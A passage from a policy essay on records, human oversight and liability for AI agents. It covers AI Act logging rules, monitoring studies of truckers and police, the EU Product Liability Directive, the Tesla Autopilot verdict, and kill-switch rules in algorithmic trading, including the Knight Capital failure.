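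Suppose a supplier sues the furniture maker, and the court wants to know whether anyone could have stopped the orders. The purchasing agent's log may list all 6,000 orders accurately but omit who could have stopped the agent and how long they had.

Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, proposes a general test for such cases. A record is enough to answer a yes-or-no question only if someone could work out the right answer from it in every case the question covers. For example, two nights could have identical logs even though the overseer is watching and has ten minutes to cancel each order on the first night, while each order becomes final within two seconds on the second. The logs alone can't establish whether the overseer could have stopped an order in time, because the right answer differs between the two nights.

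To pass the test, Janssen argues, a record needs two features:

- legal typing, which labels events with the legal category they belong to, such as "protected data"; and
- relations, which connect events in the way the question depends on, such as who authorised an action, whether that authority was still valid, or where a piece of information came from.

One of Janssen's examples shows why a record needs to both trace information and label what is confidential. An organisation lets one AI agent read confidential documents about a deal and another send messages to a trading desk. It forbids only passing the confidential information to the traders. A log that lists the reading and the sending cannot show whether the information went from one agent to the other. A record that traces the information but does not label the documents as confidential shows that information passed between the agents,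 but not that this broke a rule.

Another example is the question "was a human able to intervene?" To answer it, a record has to show that a person had authority when the system acted and enough time to use it. Protecting a log against tampering does not help if the log never contained these facts, and Janssen predicts diminishing returns from logging more events without them.

The argument is sound but proves less than it may seem to. Janssen defines a bare log as one without typing or relations, so almost by definition it cannot be used to answer questions that depend on them. Janssen concedes that the test would be trivial if companies' logs already had both features. Courts can also look beyond the log to a staff rota, an employment contract or the suppliers' confirmations, and in a civil case they usually need only find that something is more likely than not. The test is therefore most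 useful as a list of what a claimant will have to find elsewhere if the log omits it. A supplier with no access to the furniture maker's rota could lose the case for lack of that evidence.

Janssen has planned an experiment but reported no results. Three panels of experts would answer the same questions about the same cases. The first would get only a log of actions, times and permissions. The second would also see how the events were connected, and the third would get the log, the connections and the legal labels. If the first panel did as well as the third, the test would be wrong or trivial. A fourth panel, given the log, the rota and some witness statements, would have evidence closer to what a court has.

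### Article 12 and the draft standards

Janssen finds no requirement for legal typing or relations in Article 12, the AI Act's logging rule, and relies more on Article 14, the human oversight rule. If a company's log does not contain enough information to determine whether anyone could have stepped in, the company cannot use it as evidence that effective oversight was possible, though the company might still comply with Article 12.

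Technical standards may require more. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that an international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, reached its final draft in spring 2026, alongside the European draft. The international draft includes an information model for logged events, according to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025). Fields for authority and time to intervene would fit there. Both standards are due to be published in Europe in mid-2027, about six months before Article 12 starts to apply.

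Whether a person could intervene is a matter for both the European logging standard and the companion standard on human oversight. If the first covers only what the machine did and the second covers only how to train people, companies could follow both and still have no record connecting an order with the person who might have stopped it.

Companies also do not know how much detail assessors will want. *Article 14 at runtime*, a 2026 post promoting an open-source logging tool on a European Commission forum, asks whether assessors expect evidence for each action, each session or each day. It calls this the largest uncertainty its author hears about from deployers. For the purchasing agent, a daily total would be nearly useless because it would hide the order of events during those four minutes.

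### An entry for the 3,000th order

Ordinary software traces may record every step an agent takes and still not show which steps fell under which grant of authority, as Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, point out. They propose attaching the original instruction and the chain of delegation to each action. Suppose the agent began ordering at 02:11. Combining their idea with Janssen's test, the record of its 3,000th order might contain the following (the details are invented):

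| Field | Content | What it helps establish |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Order 3,000, sent at 02:13:00 | What the agent did |
| Legal effect | Binding once the supplier confirms | Whether the furniture maker has to pay |
| Agent | Copy 2, version 4.1, with the name of the manager who approved the release | Whose decision put this version into use |
| Delegation | Purchasing manager's instruction to restock screws, valid until 31 December, not revoked | Whether the agent had authority to order |
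| Input | Supplier's price is per screw; agent read it as per box | Why the order was wrong |
| Overseer | Name, on duty, may stop the agent without asking anyone | Who could have intervened |
| Window | Supplier confirmed at 02:13:02; first alert reached the overseer at 02:15:10 | Whether there was time to intervene |

A bare log would contain only the first row. The agent cannot fill in the last row when it sends the order, so the later entries for the confirmation and the alert must include the same order number.

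This record would answer the court's question by showing that the overseer heard of the problem more than two minutes after the order became binding, too late to save it. That would make the overseer much harder to blame and would draw attention to how the software read the price.

The log of orders would not prove that the software company was careless. Janssen's test covers only findings about particular events, and carelessness is a judgment about what a company should have done. To prove it, the supplier would need the engineer's warning from March and some idea of what a check on units would have cost, neither of which belongs in the log. Under strict liability, the supplier would not need either. Janssen also stresses that a record with both features can still be false. For example, a system that copied "on duty" from the rota would show an alert overseer even if that person had gone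 home.

### Truck drivers and police officers under observation

Few studies measure how companies behave when the law requires them to log their own systems. There is better evidence on individuals, such as American truck drivers. Since 18 December 2017, nearly all heavy trucks in the United States have had to carry electronic logging devices, which record drivers' working hours and are harder to falsify than paper logbooks. The government expected drivers to be less tired, and estimated that such a rule would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

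*Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) uses data from about four million roadside inspections to compare small trucking firms, most of which waited for the federal rule before installing monitoring devices, with large firms that had used them for years. According to the University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*, firms with a single truck committed 43% fewer violations of the limits on working hours but 26% more unsafe-driving violations, such as speeding. The article also reports that small firms' crashes did not fall and may have risen. Elking (2022) also found that the rule had not reduced road deaths.

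This is probably because most of these drivers earn more when they cover more miles. Once they could no longer hide extra hours, some apparently made up the distance by driving faster, which the devices did not monitor. Scott and colleagues call this offence displacement. Their data end less than nine months after the rule began, so drivers may have adjusted since.

The same research gives some support to mandatory records, because drivers did change the behaviour that the devices recorded. *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, an earlier summary by the three researchers in MH&L News, follows drivers who own and run a single truck. Inspectors found an intentional breach of the hours rules in 10.6% of inspections before the mandate, 8.0% once it took effect, and 6.0% after the authorities raised the penalties for driving without a device. The researchers suggest that the remaining breaches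 continued because drivers so rarely met an inspector.

AI companies could respond in a similar way. If authorities check how fast overseers answer alerts because the log happens to record it, the furniture maker may hire faster overseers while nobody examines how the agent reads price lists.

Police body cameras record far more than a driver's hours. *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, by Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, reports a trial in Washington, DC, that randomly assigned 1,189 officers to wear cameras and 1,035 to go without, and followed them for at least seven months. According to their working paper, *Evaluating the Effects of Police Body-Worn Cameras* (2017), officers without cameras reported about 807 uses of force per 1,000 officers a year. Officers with cameras reported about 74 more, a difference that could easily be due to chance.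 Civilian complaints did not differ detectably either.

The officers who had cameras used them, uploading about 665 videos a year each, compared with 14 for the others. Yokum and colleagues also found no effect at night, when fewer people film, which counts against the idea that bystanders' phones had already made officers careful. Officers without cameras often worked beside officers who had them, which could have hidden an effect, though neither group's behaviour changed noticeably when the cameras arrived. Washington's police had also gone through years of reform under federal supervision, so there may have been less misconduct left to prevent.

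The trial detected no effect, but its results are compatible with anything from about 95 fewer uses of force per 1,000 officers to 250 more. A fall of roughly 12% therefore remains possible, though the large improvement that many people expected is very unlikely. Yokum and colleagues also found no clear benefit of the footage as evidence in court, but their court data were limited and concerned charges against the people officers had arrested, not against the officers.

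### When someone uses the recording

A field trial in commercial vehicle fleets had a better result. *Traffic accident reduction by monitoring driver behaviour with in-car data recorders* covered 840 vehicles, 270 of them with recorders, and 1,836 accidents. The researchers matched each of seven fleets that used recorders with at least one similar fleet that did not, and estimated that the recorders reduced accidents by about 20%. Drivers knew a device was running and were also confronted with their own recorded driving. However, the researchers did not assign the recorders at random, and managers who agree to such a trial may already care more about safety.

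An American study separates being recorded from having someone use the recording. Bell, Taylor and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of an in-vehicle monitoring system (IVMS) to reduce risky driving behaviors*, put cameras and sensors in 315 vehicles at two companies. Every vehicle, including those in the control group, recorded its driver throughout. In one period, some drivers also had a cab light that flashed after a harsh manoeuvre. In another, they had the light and reviewed videos of their risky driving with their supervisors.

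With the light alone, risky driving did not fall measurably more than in the control group. With both the light and the meetings, the odds of risky driving fell to about half of what the control group's trend would have predicted. The supervisors did use the videos, meeting at least once with 88% of the drivers whose recordings showed serious risks.

The study measured risky driving rather than crashes, and only one of the two companies assigned its sites at random. It does not show that drivers feared punishment. Supervisors were trained to act like a sports coach reviewing a match, and the improvement lasted after the meetings stopped, so some drivers had probably just learned to drive better.

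These studies plausibly differ in whether someone with power over the recorded person regularly reviewed the record and acted on it. Supervisors did so in the American fleets. Roadside inspectors rarely did so for truckers' hours, and a trucker who owns the business has no supervisor. The Washington trial varied who wore a camera, not whether a superior reviewed the footage, so it cannot show what regular review would have achieved. The comparison is loose because the studies cover different people and kinds of harm. Only Bell and colleagues kept the recording constant and changed how people used it.

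If the same is true of AI companies, a log that nobody opens until a lawsuit will probably change little. The software company would benefit more if it had an engineer read a sample of the agent's orders every week, provided that engineer could change the agent. If the agent had already confused units on orders too small to draw complaints, the engineer might have found the flaw before the bad night. Article 12 allows for this, since one purpose of the logs is to support the provider's monitoring after sale. But this benefit comes from learning, and a company could get it without expecting to answer to anyone.

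### Why companies keep thin records

A company that monitors its employees also creates evidence against itself. The legal scholar Jennifer Arlen analysed this problem for corporate crime in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994) and restated it in *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (2012). Under the traditional American rule, a company is liable for crimes its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it tried to prevent them and reported them itself. Monitoring deters some of those crimes, but it also makes the authorities more likely to learn of the rest. If the added risk of discovery outweighs the fall in crime, the company is better off not monitoring.

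The earlier example of a provider whose agent has a 10% chance each year of causing EUR 100 million of harm shows how this could work for AI. Suppose detailed logs would help its engineers find faults, cutting the chance to 8%, but would also raise the tracing probability from 0.2 to 0.6. Expected harm would fall from EUR 10 million to EUR 8 million a year, but the damages the provider expects to pay would rise from EUR 2 million to EUR 4.8 million. If logs triple the tracing probability, they reduce the provider's expected damages only if they cut the risk by more than two thirds.

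The provider would still keep some records, because engineers need them to fix faults. But it would have reason to keep error messages and leave out who approved the release or how long an overseer had to act. The AI Act probably does not require logs for the purchasing agent, so if Arlen is right, the agent's logs would be sparse.

Arlen writes about crime by employees, who may behave better because they know someone is watching. Logging does not deter an AI purchasing agent in this way, so the provider gains only what its engineers learn from the logs. The provider therefore has even less incentive to keep them.

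Lawmakers could reward companies that monitor themselves by reducing the fines or damages they owe. In the example, damages would have to fall from EUR 100 million to below about EUR 42 million before detailed logs cost the provider no more than thin ones. A government can reduce a criminal fine without hurting anyone, but reducing damages would leave the suppliers with less money.

Rewards can also be too small to work. Since 1991, American sentencing guidelines have offered lower fines to companies that monitor themselves, report crimes and cooperate. Arlen concludes that the reductions are too small, especially for large companies whose managers took part in the crime. Crimes at listed companies lasted as long after the guidelines as before, which fits that conclusion but does not prove it.

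By the end of 1996, at least 18 American states had taken another approach, giving companies some form of legal privilege for their internal environmental audits. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, find this approach also flawed. A similar privilege for an AI agent's logs would let the software company learn from them without fear, but the suppliers could not use them to prove their case.

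Arlen and Kraakman favour high penalties that are reduced if a company monitors itself and reports what it finds. Even a company that did everything right would pay multiplied damages. In the example, a provider with detailed logs would pay about EUR 167 million, or an average of EUR 8 million a year. Thin logs would be the more expensive choice only if a provider that kept them had to pay more than EUR 400 million, which few providers could afford.

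A fine for missing logs requires much less money. Under ordinary damages, detailed logs cost the provider an extra EUR 2.8 million a year, not counting the cost of keeping them. An annual chance of about 19% of receiving the AI Act's maximum fine of EUR 15 million would offset that. The truck drivers' response to higher penalties suggests such fines can work if inspections are frequent enough. EU courts will also be able to presume a product is defective if its maker withholds evidence they ordered it to disclose, which makes a missing log riskier.

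An authority can fine a company for leaving information out of its logs only if the law requires the company to record it. If the final standards require only actions and times, a provider could submit 6,000 accurate log lines and owe no fine, even though none of them would show that the overseer never had a chance to stop the orders.

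## Whether liability reaches the company that can change the design

A supplier could have a perfect log of the 6,000 orders and still be unable to make the software company pay, because compensation would depend on liability law. The EU rewrote part of that law in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive. The directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defective products, counts software as a product, and covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026.

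The directive would not help the suppliers. Under Article 6, it compensates only individuals, and only for death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for work. The suppliers lost money, so they would have to rely on contracts and national law.

Another invented case shows what the directive can do. A hospital uses an infusion pump with an AI system that sets each patient's dose of a sedative. The system reads a patient's weight in pounds as kilograms and gives more than twice the right dose in 40 seconds. The nurse hears the alarm after a minute and presses stop, but the patient suffers lasting harm. The pump's maker is the provider, the hospital is the deployer and the nurse is the overseer.

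### From a breached duty to a payment

The patient would sue the pump's maker. The explanatory recitals of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) treat AI providers as manufacturers. The hospital would normally owe nothing under the directive unless it had substantially modified the pump. The patient would have to prove the injury, the defect, and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

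Under Article 9, once the patient has shown that the claim is plausible, the court must order the maker to disclose the relevant evidence it has, within the limits of what is necessary and proportionate. The court can also require the maker to present the evidence in an understandable form, so the patient could get a readable timeline of the night instead of a million log lines.

Article 10 makes the case easier to prove. In four situations it has the court presume part of what the patient would otherwise have to prove:

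| Situation | What the patient must show | What the court presumes |
|---|---|---|
| The maker has the log but withholds it | The maker failed to disclose relevant evidence as required | A defect |
| The pump lacks a required logging function, or its stop function does not work | The pump breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect |
| The pump obviously malfunctions in ordinary use | The malfunction caused the injury | A defect |
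| The log is complete, but nobody can explain the dose | Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link, or both |

If the patient establishes a defect and the injury is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court also presumes that the defect caused the injury. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions.

The recitals mention a missing logging function as grounds for presuming a defect. But a missing log does not typically cause an overdose, so the patient might still struggle to prove causation and have to argue that proof is excessively difficult. The maker would then have trouble responding, because a developer would normally use logs to rebut such a presumption, as Htin notes.

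The patient's case is harder if the log has been deleted, because Article 9 covers only evidence that the maker still has. The AI Act can let companies delete logs after six months, but the patient has three years to sue after learning of the injury, the defect and who is liable. The log may also be on the hospital's servers. The hospital is not a defendant, and the directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law.

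If the stop button was broken, the maker could reply that a working one would not have helped, because the overdose took only 40 seconds. That might well show that the broken button did not cause the injury. But the maker would also be admitting that no nurse could have stopped the pump in time, which would help the patient argue that "effective" oversight under Article 14 of the AI Act required a dose limit set in advance. A missing dose limit typically leads to overdoses, so the court would presume that it caused the injury. The oversight duty therefore leads most directly to compensation if courts read "effective" strictly.

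Article 14 may add little here, because a pump that doubles the dose is obviously malfunctioning. It would matter more if the dose were only slightly too high and experts disagreed about whether the system had made a mistake. Nobody can rely on a breach of Article 14 yet, because it will not apply to AI in medical devices until August 2028.

The directive also makes it harder to shift the blame to the nurse. Under Article 13, a court cannot reduce what the maker owes just because a third party contributed to the harm. It can reduce the amount only for the fault of the injured person, or of someone for whom that person is responsible. An injured bystander can therefore claim the full loss from the maker even if an overseer was careless, though a careless overseer who was injured might receive less. According to the recitals, a warning does not make a defective product safe, and makers have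 to expect some lapses of concentration.

### What the directive leaves out

Under the directive's recitals, purely financial loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not by themselves create liability. This excludes much of the harm that the AI Act's high-risk rules address. Stand-alone high-risk systems often help decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place, and someone they treat unfairly usually suffers no physical injury. The directive's presumptions are therefore most useful for AI in physical products.

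A second law would have filled part of this gap. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims under national law, which can include discrimination and, in some countries, financial loss. Claimants would still have had to prove that a company breached a duty of care, but in many cases the court would then have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's output. The proposal listed the breaches that would count for providers of high-risk systems. One was failing to design a system that people could effectively oversee, so the directive would have linked Article 14 directly to compensation.

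The Commission dropped the proposal from its work programme on 11 February 2025, and *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* finds no successor under consideration. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October 2026 for a new liability law, while a leading centre-right member argued that the AI Act was enough.

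Many EU countries have also been slow to write the Product Liability Directive into national law. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only three of the 27 member states had finished: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known progress. Germany's parliament has since passed its law, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that the Austrian government had still not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline.

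These delays matter because an injured person generally cannot enforce an EU directive directly against a company. Where a country has not yet passed a law implementing the directive, its courts have to interpret the old rules in line with the directive as far as they can. National versions may also differ. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden propose a less demanding test for when proof counts as excessively difficult, which could help claimants there.

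### California's ban on blaming the AI

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a company sued over an AI system it developed, modified or used cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A software company in California could not escape liability by saying that its purchasing agent had decided on the 6,000 orders by itself.

Under AB 316, the claimant still has to prove a case under existing law, and the company can still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm or that someone else, including the overseer, was at fault. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November 2026 over a break-in by the company's agents, could become an early test of AB 316.

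The EU directive treats unpredictable AI similarly. Under its recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm the behaviour causes. The manufacturer has a defence if it proves that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. That defence would not cover confusing pounds with kilograms, because anyone could have tested for the error.

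### Benavides v. Tesla

An American jury has divided responsibility between an inattentive human and the maker of an automated system. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the driver-assistance system Autopilot on. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that he dropped his phone, bent down to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. The car hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

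McGee's role was much like an overseer's, because Autopilot was steering while he was supposed to watch the road. He was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. He settled with Angulo and with Benavides Leon's family, who then took Tesla to trial. They argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and did too little to keep them attentive, while Tesla blamed McGee.

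According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the jury in August 2025 found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee responsible for the rest. It valued the losses at about $129 million. Tesla owed only its share of that, about $42.6 million, but the jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

Data from the car played a large part in the trial. The Washington Post reported after the verdict that the car had sent a record of the crash to Tesla within minutes and then deleted its own copy. Tesla said for years it could not find the record. An expert for the plaintiffs eventually recovered the data from the car's computer, and Tesla then found its copy. The plaintiffs used the data to show the jury what the car had detected before the impact, and argued that the car should have warned McGee.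 Tesla's lawyers admitted that the company had handled the data clumsily but denied hiding it.

This is good evidence that records can help prove a case against a maker, though the plaintiffs needed a skilled expert and years of litigation to get them. Under the EU directive, if Tesla had failed to hand over such a record, the court would have presumed a defect. Tesla would also have been liable for all of the victims' losses if the car was defective, whatever McGee did, but the directive does not provide for punitive damages.

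In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending. In July a coalition led by the Chamber asked the appeals court not to create a duty to fit safety features that are not standard in the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that there is no basis for punishing Tesla because the jury held the driver mainly responsible.

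According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, three states want the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. If the court based that limit on only Tesla's share of the compensation, Tesla would pay about $170 million in total, still more than the victims' whole loss. Without punitive damages, it would pay a third of that loss and have much less reason to prevent such crashes.

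The verdict may have made Tesla more willing to settle. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement in this case (Electrek, 2026), but in September 2026 it settled another lawsuit over an Autopilot death (Carscoops, *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death*, 2026). It is harder to credit the verdict with safer cars, because Tesla had already strengthened Autopilot's checks on driver attention in about two million American cars in December 2023, after a federal safety investigation.

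### Whether liability changes what makers build

Studies of other industries compare many products or companies, which makes it easier to see how makers respond. In *Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (2021), the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo examined medical scanners that use radiation. In October 2009 the public learned that a Los Angeles hospital had given 206 patients about eight times the normal dose during brain scans. The error had continued for 18 months even though the scanners displayed the dose.

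Galasso and Luo compared patents and new product approvals for radiation devices with those for other medical devices, before and after the news. Makers of radiation devices developed more technology to reduce the risk and released more new products. In 2010 the industry also agreed on a feature, similar to a cap on orders, that warns the operator before a scan if the dose would exceed a set level.

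However, the study does not isolate the effect of liability. The accidents led to lawsuits, but they also worried patients, hospitals and regulators, and Galasso and Luo attribute the change to a greater perception of risk. Makers might have responded the same way without the lawsuits.

Their study of medical implants, *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), looks more directly at liability. In the 1980s Vitek, a small American company, sold jaw implants containing Teflon from the chemical company DuPont. The implants failed, Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont, whose Teflon had cost only a few cents per implant. DuPont won nearly all the cases but spent heavily on lawyers. Suppliers of silicone for breast implants faced similar lawsuits. DuPont and other large companies then stopped supplying materials for permanent implants.

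Galasso and Luo found that patenting of implants fell by about 36% compared with other medical devices after 1990. The suppliers' patenting of new materials did not fall measurably. Liability had discouraged innovation among companies further down the supply chain because they could no longer get the materials they needed.

One likely reason the results differed is that only some of the companies facing the risk could reduce it. Scanner makers could add a dose warning. DuPont had no control over how Vitek designed an implant, so its easiest way to avoid lawsuits was to stop selling to implant makers. The software company is more like a scanner maker because it can add a check on units. A company that supplies only the underlying AI model may be closer to DuPont, and might refuse to let customers use the model in medical devices.

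The amount of liability seems to matter too. In a 1993 study of American manufacturers, the economists Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that companies with higher liability costs spent more on product research, except at very high costs, where the relationship reversed. At the average level, liability was associated with about 15% more research spending relative to sales. Other differences between the companies may explain part of this, and more research does not necessarily make products safer.

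Making manufacturers pay can also make users less careful. Since 1994, makers of small aircraft in the United States have generally had no product liability for aircraft over 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok (2012) found that accidents became less likely when aircraft passed that age, apparently because pilots and owners took more care. The makers could hardly redesign planes they had sold 18 years earlier, so the finding is little evidence of how liability affects design. But it suggests that the furniture maker might not set a spending limit if it knew the software company would pay for everything.

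None of these studies covers AI. They suggest that the prospect of paying for harm can change what companies develop, but also show that a company may respond by leaving the market. Software makers can usually change a product more cheaply than implant makers, even after selling it, which is a reason to expect them to redesign more often and leave the market less often.

### Contracts, small companies and insurers

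Even if a court orders the pump's maker to pay, someone else may bear the cost. Article 15 of the directive prevents the maker from limiting by contract what it owes the patient, but a contract can still require the hospital to reimburse the maker. Another provision lets a manufacturer agree not to recover its losses from a small software company whose faulty component caused the harm. The only company able to fix the fault might then pay nothing, unless the patient had sued it directly.

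Contracts matter even more for financial losses, which the directive does not cover. Software companies commonly limit their liability to a year's fees. If the furniture maker pays EUR 20,000 a year for the purchasing agent and owes its suppliers EUR 300,000 in compensation, it could recover at most EUR 20,000 under such a contract. Banks are also refusing to cover losses caused by agents. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase warned in October 2026 that customers who give an agent their login details will bear the losses.

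Some companies, such as Vitek, are too small to pay the people they harm. The directive lets countries set up compensation schemes for victims of insolvent manufacturers but does not require them to. When a manufacturer is outside the EU, the directive also makes importers and certain other companies in the EU liable. Victims are then more likely to be paid, but an importer cannot redesign the pump and can only press the manufacturer to do so.

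Insurance against such losses is also becoming harder to rely on. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced exclusions for generative AI that insurers can choose to add to their policies. The broadest stops a company's general liability policy from covering injury and property damage arising from generative AI. It would probably apply to a purchasing agent built on a language model, but might not apply to a pump that only calculates doses. Some insurers sell separate policies for AI risks.

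How much an exclusion weakens deterrence depends on what the insurer was doing before it excluded the risk. In the earlier example, the provider's agent has a 10% chance each year of causing EUR 100 million of harm, and a EUR 2 million safeguard would cut that chance to 4%. Suppose the provider has assets of EUR 10 million and insurance for the other EUR 90 million, and victims can prove their case 60% of the time. If the insurer checks for the safeguard and lowers the premium to match the risk, the safeguard saves the provider about EUR 3.6 million a year, so the provider buys it. Htin describes insurers regulating AI risk in this way.

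If the provider has no insurance, or its insurer charges the same premium either way, the safeguard saves it only EUR 360,000, so it does without the safeguard. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* makes the related point that cover from an insurer who does not monitor the provider is no guide to how good the provider is. If the insurer never checked, an exclusion would barely change the provider's reasons to be careful, but the provider's victims would have to share EUR 10 million instead of EUR 100 million.

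## Algorithmic trading, where a kill function has long been mandatory

Algorithmic trading is the closest existing test of the full set of proposed oversight duties. Trading software sends orders far faster than anyone can follow, and financial supervisors already require nearly everything that defenders of oversight duties ask for: a way to stop the system, named people, written authority and records. Supervisors also check whether firms have these safeguards, which an insurer may never do, and fine firms that fall short.

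In algorithmic trading, a program determines whether to send an order to buy or sell, or sets the order's price, timing or quantity, with little or no human involvement. A firm can't escape the rules by having a trader approve each order before it is sent. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), guidance from the EU's financial markets regulator, counts this as algorithmic trading too, because the program has still set the details.

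### Machines stop the orders and people answer for the restart

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets out the detailed EU rules. It has applied since January 2018, and the UK kept it after leaving the EU. Article 12(1) requires a kill function that lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every trading venue it uses. The kill function cannot reverse a completed trade. At the furniture maker, it would have cancelled the orders that suppliers had not yet confirmed and left the confirmed ones in place.

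Article 12(3) also requires the firm to be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. In this case, as defenders of oversight duties argue, the duty to stop comes with a duty to know who is responsible.

Most of the stopping happens automatically, under Article 15. Software must check each order against limits on price, value and volume before it leaves the firm, and must cap the number of messages the firm sends. The firm also needs a throttle, which counts how often an algorithm has repeated its strategy and disables the system after a set number of repetitions. The system stays off until a designated staff member turns it back on. The firm can send a blocked order only for a specific trade in exceptional circumstances, after the risk management staff have checked it and a designated person has authorised it.

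Article 16 requires both the trader in charge of the algorithm and a risk control function independent of that trader to monitor trading as it happens, with alerts that arrive within five seconds of the event. Supervisors and trading venues must be able to reach the monitoring staff at any time. The firm must test its contact procedures, including those for nights and weekends, so that people with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency.

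The purchasing agent case shows how much each rule would help. The agent placed about 25 orders a second, so an alert after five seconds would have reached the overseer after about 125 orders instead of all 6,000. If the overseer then took 30 seconds to read the alert and press stop, the agent would have placed another 750 orders. A throttle set at 50 orders would have stopped the agent after two seconds, even if nobody was awake.

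The European Commission regulation also requires oversight before a kill function is needed. Under Article 5, someone designated by senior management must authorise the release of an algorithm that executes orders, and any substantial update to it. For every material change to the software, the firm must record when it happened, what it was, who made it and who approved it. Article 8 requires the firm to set limits before release, including on the price, value and number of orders. Each year the firm must also assess its own compliance and write a report, which its internal auditors, if it has any, must check and senior management must approve. The assessment must include testing the firm's systems with twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months.

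Unlike the AI Act, the trading regulation also requires drills, because firms must test their arrangements for shutting down an algorithm every year.

The PRA's *Algorithmic trading* (2018) sets further expectations for British banks and large investment firms. Each firm should assign ownership of its kill-switch controls, give every algorithm an owner who is accountable for its use and performance, and include algorithmic trading in a senior manager's statement of responsibilities. The firm should have both manual and automatic ways to stop trading, and should periodically check how quickly they work. Restarting has to be manual, and the written procedure must identify who has the authority to do it.

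Together, the rules divide the work as follows:

| Stage | What the software does | What people answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Runs in a separate test environment | Setting the limits and authorising the release |
| As each order leaves | Blocks orders outside the limits | Any exception to a block |
| After too many repetitions | Shuts the algorithm off | Deciding whether to turn it back on |
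| When something looks wrong | Sends an alert within five seconds | Investigating and, if necessary, withdrawing from the market |
| In an emergency | Cancels unexecuted orders | Following a written policy on using the kill function |
| Every year | Runs at twice its recent peak | Approving the assessment and fixing what it finds |

Most decisions in the right-hand column allow some time to think. The person who restarts an algorithm can look at what it did, ask its owner why, and leave it off overnight. Unlike the furniture maker's overseer, that person can meet all the requirements Crootof and colleagues set for someone who answers for a decision.

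### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The United States already had similar rules. In November 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted the Market Access Rule, which requires brokers to have automatic limits that keep erroneous or excessive orders from reaching the market. Brokers must also describe their controls in writing, review them regularly, and have the chief executive certify each year that the controls comply with the rule. Knight Capital, a broker involved in about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, was subject to these requirements when its software failed on 1 August 2012.

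The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes a program called a router, which Knight used to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. The router still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That code sent small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the program without retesting the old code, which would no longer stop sending orders when the customer's order was complete.

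In late July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on the old code, so when customers' orders reached the eighth server on 1 August, the old code began sending orders continuously. Over 45 minutes, while handling 212 customer orders, the router bought and sold more than 397 million shares in 4 million trades.

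Knight lost more than $460 million, which nearly bankrupted it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Knight merged with another trading company the following July.

Knight had several chances to limit the damage. Starting at about 8 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and described an error. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The unwanted shares collected in an account with a $2 million limit that no software enforced. At that morning's average rate, the positions would have passed $2 million in about one second.

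Knight relied on people to watch its positions instead. Their monitoring tool sent no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff noticed the account filling up when the market opened but could not quickly find out why. While the router kept trading, technicians tried to repair it and removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly. Those servers then ran the old code too, which made the problem worse.

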